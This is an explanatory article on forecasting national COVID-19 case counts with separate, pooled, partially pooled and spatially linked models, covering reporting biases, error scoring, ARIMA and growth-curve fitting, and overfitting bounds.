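# Forecasting COVID-19 infections: separate country models, pooled models and spatially linked models

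## National case counts and the four ways to model them

COVID-19 forecasting means using past case counts to estimate how many new infections a country will report over the coming days or weeks. Health authorities used such forecasts during the pandemic to follow the epidemic and plan hospital capacity. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, spread worldwide from January 2020, and nearly every country published a running count of its cases, which gave forecasters about two hundred series for the same virus. They could fit a model to each country alone, train one model on all countries, fit country models that share some information, or use infections in neighbouring countries as an input to each country's forecast. Which works best depends a good deal on the quality of the counts and on how one measures error.

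### What a case count records

Forecasters want to know the number of infections, but their data are reported cases, which include only infected people who took a test, tested positive and were recorded in a national database. Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, combined cases, hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys to estimate total infections. They estimated that only 6.9% of the world's infections had been recorded as cases by 14 November 2021. The share differed widely even among nearby countries: 48.8% in Slovenia, 26.4% in Czechia, 18.1% in Poland and 7.3% in Albania. One reported case therefore represented about two infections in Slovenia and about fourteen in Albania. The estimates are uncertain (27% to 66% for Slovenia). The most consistent predictor of the share was the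 number of tests per person.

Undercounting infections does little harm to a forecast of growth if the share detected stays constant. If a country always detects one infection in five, its reported cases rise and fall by the same percentages as its infections. But if it doubles that share over four weeks, its reported cases will grow by about 19% a week even if infections stay constant. Differences in detection between countries also matter when one country's count is used in another's forecast, because a thousand reported cases in Albania and a thousand in Slovenia correspond to epidemics of very different size.

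Daily counts also follow a weekly cycle that differs by country. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, found that under-reporting at weekends was the main pattern in data from 200 countries. Sudan caught up on Mondays and Japan over the whole working week, while in Israel the dip fell on Friday and Saturday. For the United Kingdom, they compared deaths by date of reporting with deaths by the date on the death certificate. The cycle was strong in the first series and absent from the second, so it came from reporting and not from the disease. They had no such comparison for other countries, and case counts may also depend on which days people go for a test.

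Most forecasters deal with this by using weekly totals or seven-day averages, which seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, added up the counts from 13 US states with mostly daily reporting into weekly totals, then used an algorithm to spread each total back over its days. Forecasts from the reconstructed series did about as well as forecasts from the real daily counts, apart from a slight disadvantage in the first months. Correcting each weekday separately is riskier because the weekday pattern changes. Reporting in these states peaked on Tuesdays in the summer of 2020 and on Fridays in the following winter.

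Authorities also revise published case counts by adding late reports, moving cases between dates, and sometimes lowering a cumulative total, which produces a negative count for that week. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) used 92 weeks of data from 32 European countries and removed an average of 12 weekly case counts per country, 13% of the record, as anomalies. Real-time forecasters cannot do this because they don't yet know which of the latest figures will change. Tests on cleaned historical data are therefore easier than forecasting in real time.

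The main weakness of a national series is that it contains few separate events. Nash and colleagues divide the American record from March 2020 to February 2022 into six phases, including a summer surge, a winter surge, the vaccine rollout and the Delta and Omicron waves. Those two years provide about a hundred weekly counts but only six phases, each with its own mix of variants, immunity and restrictions. A model has only a handful of examples from which to learn how waves begin and end, and the next wave may resemble none of them. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues note in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that the extent and timing of vaccination, waning immunity and new variants also differed between European countries.

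Such counts have since become scarce. Only 55 countries reported any new cases in the 28 days to 26 July 2026, and the World Health Organization (WHO) warns that the figures no longer represent infection rates because testing and reporting have declined. Most evidence on forecasting methods therefore comes from 2020 to 2022.

### Growth rates, horizons and the logarithmic scale

If each infected person passes the virus on to the same number of others, cases change by a constant percentage each week. Modellers therefore usually take the natural logarithm of the counts, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. The growth rate is the change in that logarithm from one day or week to the next. A rise from 1,000 to 1,200 weekly cases gives a growth rate of 0.18, the fall back to 1,000 gives −0.18, and a doubling gives 0.69. Small growth rates roughly equal the percentage change,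 so 0.05 means growth of about 5%.

The logarithm also removes the effect of country size. A rise from 100,000 to 120,000 cases has the same growth rate as a rise from 1,000 to 1,200, so a data set can include both large and small countries without the large ones dominating. Very low counts are still a problem. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers, including Bosse and colleagues, usually add one to every count first. A rise from zero cases to three then appears to be a fourfold increase.

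The horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, usually one to four weeks. Sherratt and colleagues note that COVID-19 typically passes from one person to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast beyond two weeks holds only if transmission and detection both stay stable in the meantime. Bosse and colleagues show that a forecast's error on the logarithmic scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the horizon. A forecast that overestimates the weekly growth rate by 0.1 is therefore about 11% too high after one week and 49% too high after four.

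The lookback window is the stretch of recent data that a model takes as input. With a window of eight weeks and a horizon of two, a year of weekly counts gives 43 training pairs of input and outcome. Consecutive pairs share seven of their eight input weeks, so together they contain less information than 43 independent pairs would.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

The mean absolute error is the average gap between forecast and outcome, ignoring sign. It is measured in cases, so large countries and the peaks of waves dominate it. The percentage error divides each gap by the outcome, which makes countries of different sizes comparable, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) advise caution in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur gives the same percentage error as forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the larger miss matters far more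 to a hospital. The percentage error also rewards guessing low, because it cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when a forecast is too high.

Bosse and colleagues prefer to score the logarithms of forecast and outcome alongside the raw counts. If cases stay at 1,000 for two weeks, a forecaster who puts weekly growth 0.2 too high misses by 492 cases, and one who puts it 0.2 too low misses by 330. On the logarithmic scale both miss by 0.4, which is fair if the task is to estimate growth. The logarithmic scale also gives less weight to missed peaks and more to missed upswings, when numbers are still low and a warning is most useful. Using it changed the ranking of models in their European data. Bracher and colleagues regard the extra weight that raw counts give to large outbreaks as a virtue, because they have a different view of what forecasts are for. The choice of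 scale affects comparisons between countries, since a method that improves forecasts for small countries may look excellent on one scale and unremarkable on the other.

Forecasts usually come with intervals, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside 95% intervals. If only 70% do, the forecaster was overconfident. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, though, because a very wide interval contains nearly every outcome.

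The weighted interval score penalizes forecast intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome. The score for a single interval is its width plus, if the outcome lies outside it, the distance to the nearer end multiplied by 2/α. Here α is the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to miss, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.1 for a 90% interval. To combine several intervals, one multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds up the results and half the absolute error of the median forecast, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. Lower scores are better.

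Suppose a forecast has a median of 1,000 cases, a 50% interval from 900 to 1,150 and a 90% interval from 700 to 1,500, and the outcome is 1,200.

- The median misses by 200, and half of that is 100.
- The 50% interval is 250 wide and misses by 50, so it scores 250 + 4 × 50 = 450. Multiplied by 0.25, that is 112.5.
- The 90% interval is 800 wide and contains the outcome. Multiplied by 0.05, that is 40.

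The sum is 252.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 101. Other forecasts with the same median do worse:

| Forecast (median 1,000, outcome 1,200) | 50% interval | 90% interval | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 900–1,150 | 700–1,500 | 101 |
| Too narrow | 980–1,020 | 950–1,050 | 178 |
| Single number, no intervals | – | – | 200 |
| Too wide | 500–1,800 | 100–4,000 | 248 |

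When a forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error. The score is therefore easy to interpret as a distance in cases, adjusted for the uncertainty the forecaster stated.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple forecast that the model must beat to be useful. The usual baseline repeats the last observed value for every horizon and bases its intervals on the size of past weekly changes. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub used to judge weekly forecasts from many independent teams. Evaluators often divide a model's score by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears useful. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 preprint, tested ten baselines and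 found that the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one was used.

### One table, four models

All four approaches start from a table with a row for each country, a column for each week, and a growth rate in every cell. To keep them comparable, each uses the same simple rule in this section, in which next week's growth equals a constant *a*, plus a multiple *b* of this week's growth, plus noise. Real models are often far more elaborate, but the differences that matter here already appear in *a* and *b*.

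A separate model uses only one row. Each country gets its own *a* and *b*, estimated from its own history, so case counts in Italy cannot affect the forecast for Spain. This allows for national differences, including how each country tests and reports. But each model has very little data, so it can overfit, meaning that it fits chance variation in a short series and does well on past data but badly on new data.

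A pooled model, which the forecasting literature calls a "global model", estimates one *a* and one *b* from every row of the table and uses them for all countries. Forecasts still differ between countries because the model applies this shared rule to each country's own recent growth. With 32 countries, the 43 training pairs from one year become 1,376, which can support a more complicated rule than any single row could. The pairs are not all independent, because a new variant may push up growth in many rows in the same weeks.

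In partial pooling each row keeps its own *a* and *b*, but the model assumes that these numbers vary around a common average and pulls each country's estimates towards it. A country with a long, steady record stays close to the values estimated from its own row alone, while a country with five erratic weeks ends up near the average of the others.

In a spatially linked model, next week's growth in Spain depends on this week's growth in Spain and in France, Portugal and elsewhere, with each other country weighted by distance, a shared border or the number of travellers. Arino (2021) explains the reasoning behind such models in *Describing, modelling and forecasting the spatial and temporal spread of COVID-19*. An imported case brings the infection to a new place, where it multiplies and then spreads to other places. Air travel largely drives the first arrivals, while local conditions drive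 the growth that follows. If that is right, links between countries should improve forecasts most at the start of an outbreak or when a new variant is arriving, and less once the virus is circulating widely.

A spatially linked model often has one set of parameters for all countries, so it can gain from pooling their data as well as from the links between them. If it beats a collection of separate models, either gain could be responsible. Comparing it with a model trained on the same countries without links helps separate the two. Another check is to shuffle the links at random. If the forecasts get no worse, the original links weren't improving them.

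### Estimation noise against bias

Choosing between separate and pooled models involves a trade-off between estimation noise and bias. Separate models have more noise because a short series gives unreliable parameter estimates, and slightly different random fluctuations in the same epidemic would have produced a different fitted model. More data reduces this noise. Pooled models have more bias because countries differ, so a rule fitted to all of them is slightly wrong for each, and adding more countries does not fix this. Partial pooling allows some of each error, with the aim of reducing the total, and the best balance shifts as a country's record grows longer.

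A deliberately simple case puts numbers on this. Suppose every country has a true average weekly growth rate, and a forecaster wants to estimate it for one country after observing a few weeks. Three things hold:

- The growth rates observed in single weeks scatter around the country's true average with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently from week to week.
- The true averages differ between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1.
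- The forecaster knows the average over all countries exactly.

Cases in a typical week can be about 35% above or 26% below the level that the country's own average implies. In a country one standard deviation above the norm, cases grow about 10% faster each week than in a typical country. The weekly scatter is three times as large as the difference the forecaster is trying to detect. A separate model estimates a country's growth only from that country's weekly data. The pooled model instead uses the average over all countries, and partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two estimates.

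This example assumes that each country's true average stays constant, even through a new variant or a lockdown, and that the forecaster knows the average over all countries, which in practice must be estimated. It also ignores links between neighbouring countries. These simplifications isolate one question, which is how many weeks of its own data a country needs before its own record is a better guide than other countries' records.

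## Separate models and overfitting on short national series

Forecasters who use only one country's data often fit an ARIMA model, which extends the recent pattern of the series, or a growth curve, which assumes that an outbreak follows an S-shaped path and estimates how far along it the country is. Both require no data beyond case counts, and forecasters used them widely in early 2020, when most national series were only weeks long.

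### Fitting an ARIMA model

Three whole numbers, called the order, define an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. The number *p* is how many past values the forecast uses, *d* is how many times the forecaster replaces the series with the changes between consecutive values, and *q* is how many past forecast errors the forecast uses. The rule introduced earlier, in which next week's growth equals a constant *a* plus a multiple *b* of this week's growth, is an ARIMA model of order (1,1,0) for the logarithm of weekly cases.

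Freie Universität Berlin's *ARIMA modelling in Python* lists the usual steps for fitting an ARIMA model. The forecaster plots the series to find odd values, takes logarithms if the swings grow with the counts, and takes differences until the series no longer drifts up or down. The forecaster uses correlations between each value and earlier values to make a first guess at *p* and *q*, then compares a few nearby orders and checks the errors of the best one for patterns. If a pattern remains, another order should do better.

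For each order, software finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. Adding a parameter never worsens the fit to past data, so choosing by fit alone would always favour the largest model. The usual criterion, the AICc (a small-sample version of the Akaike information criterion), therefore adds a penalty for extra parameters. It equals −2 log *L* + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *L* is the likelihood, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the number of observations, and the model with the lowest value is selected. With 200 observations, the penalty is 6.1 for three parameters and 12.4 for six. With 20 observations, it is 7.5 and 18.5, so a complicated model must fit a short series much better than a simple one to be selected.

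The forecaster applies the fitted rule once for each week ahead. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases this week, its last growth rate was 0.20, and the estimates are *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.6. Growth next week is 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14, and growth in the three weeks after that is 0.104, 0.082 and 0.069. These rates add up to 0.396, so the forecast for the fourth week is 1,000 × e^0.396 ≈ 1,486 cases.

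The interval is based on the size of the model's past errors. If the weekly error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for next week runs from about 860 to 1,540 cases. Each error also affects growth in the following weeks, so by week four the interval runs from about 530 to 4,140.

Even that range is too narrow. *Forecasting*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook, explains that the calculation covers only future random errors. It leaves out error in the estimated parameters and in the choice of model order, and it assumes that past patterns will continue. In the example, the standard error of *b* would be about 0.18 with 20 weeks of data. If the true value were 0.8 rather than 0.6, the four-week forecast would be 1,889 cases instead of 1,486.

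For exponential smoothing, a related family of models, R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports Hyndman's finding that 95% prediction intervals may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. In a simulation in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), coverage was only just below the intended level, but the ARIMA model had 90 observations and was given the correct order, which is unknown for real case counts.

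### Fitting a growth curve

A growth curve describes the cumulative total of cases. The logistic curve is *C*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *τ*))), where *K* is the final size of the outbreak, *r* its early growth rate and *τ* the turning point, when new cases peak and the total reaches half of *K*. Software fits the curve to the cumulative counts by finding the three values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between curve and data. The forecast is the value of the fitted curve at later dates, and its interval reflects how far the parameters can move before the fit gets noticeably worse.

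Choosing the shape of the curve is like choosing an ARIMA order. *COVID-19 Forecasts for Cuba Using Logistic Regression and Gompertz Curves* tried both the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, in which new cases peak when the outbreak has reached only 37% of its final size and then decline more slowly. The Richards curve has a fourth parameter that lets the peak come earlier or later.

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about its end. Well before the peak, the logistic formula is nearly the same as *K* e^(*r*(*t* − *τ*)), which is plain exponential growth. Doubling the final size *K* and moving the peak *τ* later by 0.69/*r* days leaves it unchanged. With growth of 0.2 a day, an outbreak that will end at 50,000 cases looks the same as one that will reach 100,000 and peak three and a half days later, or one that will reach 800,000 and peak two weeks later. The early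 data differ only by a slight bend, which a change in testing could also produce.

Estimates were unstable in fits to an earlier coronavirus outbreak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted the Richards curve to the second phase of SARS in Toronto in 2003 and refitted it as data arrived. The estimated growth rate was 0.557 with data to 25 May, 0.236 four days later and 0.367 by 6 June. The estimated final size was steadier, at 223, 271 and 249 cases, although the interval around the first estimate (200 to 247) just missed the last one. These fits also started only around the turning point, and the method detected each of the outbreak's three turning points five to ten days after it happened. Similarly, in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, the estimated final size of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreak in Brazil settled only once the data extended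 slightly past the turning point.

Cumulative counts also make the intervals too narrow. Each total contains all earlier ones, so an unusual day affects every later point, but ordinary least squares treats the points as independent. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 published estimates of how many people each Ebola patient infected. Those from cumulative counts had intervals about 85% narrower than those from weekly or similar counts, though the estimates came from different models, so the type of data may not explain the whole difference. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warned that common fitting practices can produce large errors and enough false confidence to hide them.

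Models that divide the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people include more epidemiology but have the same problem. *From apparent to true* summarises work on Wuhan by Roda and colleagues, who found that many combinations of transmission rate and detection rate fit the confirmed cases equally well but lead to different forecasts. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* notes that parameters become harder to estimate as such models grow more complex.

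### How little a short series contains

A year of daily counts may be too little data even for a model with two or three parameters, because the same infections, restrictions and reporting habits make one day's growth closely resemble the next day's. If the correlation between neighbouring days is *ρ* and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, *n* daily values contain about as much information on average growth as *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*) independent ones. A year of data is then equivalent to about 19 independent observations at a correlation of 0.9, and about nine at 0.95. A model that has to forecast when a wave will peak has even less to learn from, since a country's first year may include only one or two waves.

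In the simple case from earlier, weekly growth scatters around a country's true average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A separate model estimates that average from the country's own data, with a typical error of 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of weeks. With four weeks of data, the error is 0.3/√4 = 0.15. Over a four-week horizon this adds up to 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of e^0.6 = 1.82 in infections. If cases are flat at 1,000 a week, a forecaster whose estimate is one standard error too high will predict 1,822 a week by the end of the horizon.

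With 16 weeks of data, the error falls to 0.3/√16 = 0.075, which grows to 0.3 over the forecast horizon, or a factor of 1.35. Four times as much data halves the error. These calculations assume that the weeks are independent. If neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, 16 weeks would provide only about as much information as five independent weeks.

The same example explains much of the poor coverage of intervals. Random scatter in the four weeks ahead adds an error of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, which more data cannot reduce. If the forecaster allows for this scatter but treats the estimated growth rate as exact, the 95% interval will contain about 83% of outcomes with four weeks of data and about 92% with 16 weeks. The 83% figure lies within the range that Hyndman found in practice.

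### Why flexible models suffer most

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that a single series is usually so short that even a basic linear model will overfit it. They use a standard result from machine learning theory to relate the error on new data, *E*_out, to the error on the data used for fitting, *E*_in. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

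*E*_out < *E*_in + √[(log *M* + log(2/*δ*)) / 2*N*].

Here *N* is the number of observations, *M* is the number of functions the method could have picked, and the error measure lies between 0 and 1. If a method chooses among 1,000 functions and *δ* is 0.05, the gap between the two errors is at most 0.10 with 500 observations and at most 0.33 with 50. The formula describes the worst case and assumes independent observations. Daily case counts are not independent, so the effective *N* is smaller than the length of the series.

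Recurrent neural networks can represent far more functions. Such a network reads a series one step at a time and carries forward numbers that summarise the earlier steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of this memory it keeps. One layer with a single input and 50 memory units has four sets of 2,600 weights, or 10,400 parameters. For a country with 50 days of data, that is 208 parameters per observation, and the bound above is too loose to guarantee anything.

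A network's parameter count somewhat overstates its risk of overfitting, because stopping training early or penalising large weights makes it behave like a much smaller model. But choosing how strongly to apply these methods requires data held out from training, and a short series has little to spare. These methods also cannot make up for events missing from the data. If a country's infection curve has only risen, the training data contain no peak, so the network's forecast of one depends more on its design and starting weights than on the country's data.

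### Single-country forecasts from the spring of 2020

*Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (Chandra, Jain and Chauhan, 2022) reviewed several early forecasts and compared them with reported cases. The original papers mostly support its criticisms, but the review was too lenient in two instances.

*Statistical analysis of forecasting COVID-19 for upcoming month in Pakistan* (Yousaf, Zahir and colleagues, 2020) used ARIMA to forecast a 2.7-fold rise in confirmed cases by the end of May, with a 95% interval from 5,681 to 33,079. Pakistan reported about 70,000, more than twice the upper limit. If the central forecast was the midpoint of the interval, about 19,400, then the series ended at about 7,200 cases. The lower limit was below that, so the interval allowed the cumulative total to fall. Kashif (2021) used a simpler method, a moving average, and forecast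 over 35,000 cases by the end of May, which was also far too low.

Overfitting was probably not the main reason for the error in the forecast by Yousaf and colleagues. Pakistan's government imposed a lockdown on 23 March and lifted it on 9 May, during the month they were forecasting. In *Analysis and forecasts for trends of COVID-19 in Pakistan using Bayesian models*, Feroze (2021) attributes the error to both the small data set and the change in trend after the lockdown. Pakistan was still in its first lockdown when the forecast was made, so the available counts could not show how cases there would behave after one.

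ARIMA looked much better with more data and a shorter horizon. *Forecasting COVID-19 in Pakistan* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2020) used about four months of counts to forecast ten days ahead. It forecast 231,239 cumulative cases for 4 July, with an interval of about 5% on either side, and Feroze gives a total of 246,351 for one week later. Forecasting a cumulative total is easier than it seems, though, because most of the total is already known when the forecast is made.

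In *Forecast and evaluation of COVID-19 spreading in USA*, Velásquez and Lara (2020) applied Gaussian process regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, to 82 days of data ending on 12 April. They predicted a peak around 14 July, with 1,157,796 people infected and 132,074 deaths. By that date the United States had reported more than 3.5 million cases and 139,000 deaths, so Chandra and colleagues judged the forecast poor for cases and close for deaths.

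The closeness on deaths was a coincidence. Velásquez and Lara expected about 132,800 deaths by the end of the epidemic, fewer than 1,000 more than at the July peak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 298,266 deaths and 16.1 million cases by 14 December, according to *Optimizing COVID-19 vaccine distribution across the United States*. The forecast crossed the real curve in July, just before the forecast flattened while real deaths kept rising.

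For Canada, Chimmula and Zhang (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, trained an LSTM on data to 31 March. They forecast a peak within two weeks and an end to the outbreak around June, with perhaps a few small clusters until December. Daily cases peaked on 2 May. Chandra and colleagues called this "somewhat close", and *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods*, a systematic review, describes the forecast as accurate for the first wave. That is fair for the decline in early summer, but the outbreak did not end as forecast. *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data* records 122,392 confirmed cases by 17 August, with the epidemic still going. Chimmula and Zhang had only about 60 days of consistent counts and used 80% of their data for training, so they fitted the network to fewer than 50 days.

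Other forecasts were too high. Chandra and colleagues describe an ARIMA model that used data to 20 April to forecast 7,668 new cases a day in Saudi Arabia by 21 May. The country reported 2,532. The forecast assumed that the government would not take strict precautions, so policy may explain part of the gap.

Reviewers chose these few forecasts to discuss, so the sample can't show how often separate models failed. Most of the forecasts also looked one to three months ahead, and COVID-19 forecasts are already unreliable at four weeks, so a pooled model might have done no better. Still, their stated intervals and end dates were much too confident, as the arithmetic above would lead one to expect.

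### Remedies that need no other country

The simplest remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. *Forecasting very short time series*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, rejects the common rule that ARIMA needs at least 30 observations, because the number needed depends on the noise in the data and the size of the model. They used software to choose ARIMA models for 144 series with fewer than 20 observations. It chose models with no parameters for 54 series and one parameter for 73, and only two series got as many as three. Some of the zero-parameter models are random walks, which forecast that the last value will repeat, so the best ARIMA model for a short series may be the same as the baseline.

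Another option is to fit the model to recent weeks only, which can help despite the smaller sample because old data can be misleading. In the simple case above, suppose the true growth rate was 0.2 a week for twelve weeks and then fell to zero for the last four. A 16-week window gives an average of 0.15, which overestimates the current rate by 0.15 before any noise. With noise, its typical error is 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a window covering only the last four weeks. *Forecasting very long time series* says more generally that simple models often approximate a series well up to about 200 observations, after which their differences from reality begin to show.

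Feroze avoided a fixed window by using a Bayesian structural time series model, whose parameters can change over time. On cumulative cases in Pakistan, the model had a slightly lower root mean square percentage error than ARIMA in three of four tests, for example 7.1% against 7.9% when the last tenth of the series was held out.

Penalising large coefficients keeps all the parameters in the model but shrinks them towards zero. In ridge regression, the forecaster minimises the sum of squared errors plus *λ* times the sum of the squared coefficients. With a single input whose squared values add up to 1, an ordinary estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.8/(1 + *λ*), so a penalty of 0.25 reduces it to 0.64. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few odd weeks, but slightly too small on average. Forecasters usually choose *λ* by testing several values on held-out data, but a short series again leaves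 little data to hold out. Partial pooling works similarly but pulls each coefficient towards the average of all countries instead of towards zero.

Forecasters can also fix some parameters from outside knowledge. In a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, they can take the length of the infectious period from clinical studies and estimate only the transmission rate from case counts. The Zika study fixed the turning point in advance, because mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May and the peak had to come before then. This made the estimated final size converge as data came in. But an error in a fixed value carries over into the forecast. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* points out that the serial interval, the time between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect, differs between outbreaks of the same pathogen and can change during one.

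### What separate models do well

A separate model fits local circumstances without describing them. It can follow the country's own weekday pattern, and it needs no estimate of the share of infections that the country detects, as long as that share stays constant. Recent growth already reflects the effects of local restrictions and immunity. If a policy change is important enough to model directly, the forecaster can add its date. Feroze did this for Pakistan and estimated that ending the lockdown led to 98,768 additional cases by July 2020, with an interval of 85,544 to 111,018. That estimate assumes that the trend under lockdown would otherwise have continued, which is as risky as any extrapolation from a few weeks of data.

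Separate models also avoid errors caused by bad or irrelevant data from other countries. Chimmula and Zhang trained a second network on Italy's epidemic and used it to forecast Canada's. Its short-term error was 51.46, compared with 34.83 for the network trained on Canadian data, even though Italy's outbreak was further advanced and provided more to learn from. The test covered only about two weeks in one country, and it replaced Canada's data with Italy's rather than combining them. Still, it suggests that a short domestic series can be more useful than a longer foreign one when the two epidemics are growing at different speeds.

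## One model trained on many countries

In their experiment, Chimmula and Zhang replaced Canada's data with Italy's. A pooled model is trained on a country's own series together with those of other countries, so a single function has to fit them all.

### Building the training set

The steps are the same for a linear rule and a large neural network. The figures below follow *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts daily cases in Cyprus.

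1. The forecaster cuts each country's series into pairs of input and target. With a lookback window of 14 days and a horizon of seven, the input is 14 consecutive daily counts and the target is the next seven. Moving the window forward one day gives another pair, so a year of data gives 365 − 14 − 7 + 1 = 345 pairs.
2. The forecaster puts all countries on a common scale, usually by taking logarithms, subtracting each country's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
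3. The pairs from all countries go into one table. For 46 countries and one year, it has 15,870 rows.
4. The forecaster fits one function to the table, choosing the parameters that give the smallest average error over all rows.
5. To make a forecast, the forecaster feeds the target country's latest 14 days into the function and converts the output back into cases.

The scale used for case numbers determines how much each country affects the fit. If one country reports fifty times as many cases as another, a 10% error there is fifty times as large as a 10% error in the other country, and its square is 2,500 times as large. A least-squares fit to raw counts would therefore depend almost entirely on the large country.

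A pooled model uses other countries' data only during training. Once its parameters are fixed, this week's cases in Greece have no effect on next week's forecast for Cyprus. If a pooled model beats a separate country model, the gain comes from the additional training data, not from information about which countries are connected.

### One function for countries that differ

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that for any set of separate models, a single function used for every country can give exactly the same forecasts, however little the series have in common. Separate models for 32 countries pair each country's history with a forecast. A single function can reproduce all 32 pairs unless two identical histories have different forecasts, which cannot happen because a fitting method returns identical models for identical series.

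The proof assumes that the function uses the whole history. If it uses only the last eight weeks, two countries with the same recent weeks but different earlier waves will get the same forecast, even though separate models could give them different ones. A pooled model may therefore need a longer lookback window than the separate models it replaces. The proof also shows only that a suitable function exists, and an ordinary fitting method may not find it.

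The stronger argument for pooling concerns overfitting. The error bound from the previous section extends to *K* countries with *N* independent observations each. Let *M*₁ to *M*_K be the numbers of functions available to the separate models, and *J* the number available to the pooled model. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average error over all countries satisfies

separate: *E*_out < *E*_in + √[(log *M*₁ + … + log *M*_K + log(2/*δ*)) / 2*NK*]

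pooled: *E*_out < *E*_in + √[(log *J* + log(2/*δ*)) / 2*NK*].

The error on new data exceeds the error on past data by at most a margin that shrinks with the total number of observations and grows with the number of functions the method can choose from. Separate modelling chooses a function for each country, so every added country multiplies the number of possible combinations. With three candidate models per country, 32 countries allow 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion, combinations. Pooled modelling chooses one function for all countries, so adding countries does not add possibilities.

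With 32 countries, 50 observations each, 1,000 candidate functions and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 0.27 for separate models and 0.06 for a pooled one. Because its margin is smaller, the pooled model can be made more complicated. If each past value has one coefficient, 32 separate models with three past values each have the same margin as one pooled model with 96 past values. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend longer windows and more flexible functions for pooled models.

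Their experiments support this. On 617 monthly series from a forecasting competition, a pooled linear rule with 25 coefficients was more accurate than separate ARIMA models with about 1,600 coefficients in total. In general, separate models fitted past data more closely but lost more accuracy on new data. Pooling also forecast cumulative COVID-19 deaths in 56 regions more accurately, in a test that used the 90 days from 22 January 2020 and held out the last 14. The pooled model's error stopped falling once its input window reached seven days. These data cover only the first wave, and cumulative totals are easy to forecast.

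The bound applies to the average over all countries, so it guarantees nothing about any single country, which is what a national health ministry needs to forecast. For a single country, and with the same candidate functions, a separate model has the better worst case because it need not fit other countries' data. The bound also assumes that the series are independent, but COVID-19 variants reached many countries within weeks of each other. If weekly growth in any two countries had a correlation of 0.5, data from 32 countries would contain about as much information on average growth as data from two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent would be between four and five independent countries.

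### How soon a country's own record is better

In the simple case from earlier, countries' true average growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pooled forecaster uses the average over all countries. Its typical error is therefore 0.1 a week, however much data the target country has. Over four weeks, this error adds up to 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 in infections.

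The separate model's error is 0.3/√*n* after *n* weeks, so it takes nine weeks to fall to the pooled model's 0.10. Before then the pooled model is better. The pooled model's factor of 1.49 is between the separate model's factors from the previous section, 1.82 with four weeks of data and 1.35 with 16.

The nine-week break-even point depends on the assumed weekly scatter and differences between countries, because it is the square of their ratio, (0.3/0.1)². If countries differed twice as much, a country would need only a little over two weeks of its own data. If growth in neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 27 weeks. Estimating the average over all countries matters less. With four weeks of data from each of 31 other countries, it raises the pooled error from 0.10 to about 0.105 and lowers the break-even point to roughly eight weeks.

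Real pooled models usually stay useful for longer than this. They take the target country's recent weeks as input, so they are less rigid than a fixed average, and the separate country models they are compared with have many parameters to estimate instead of one.

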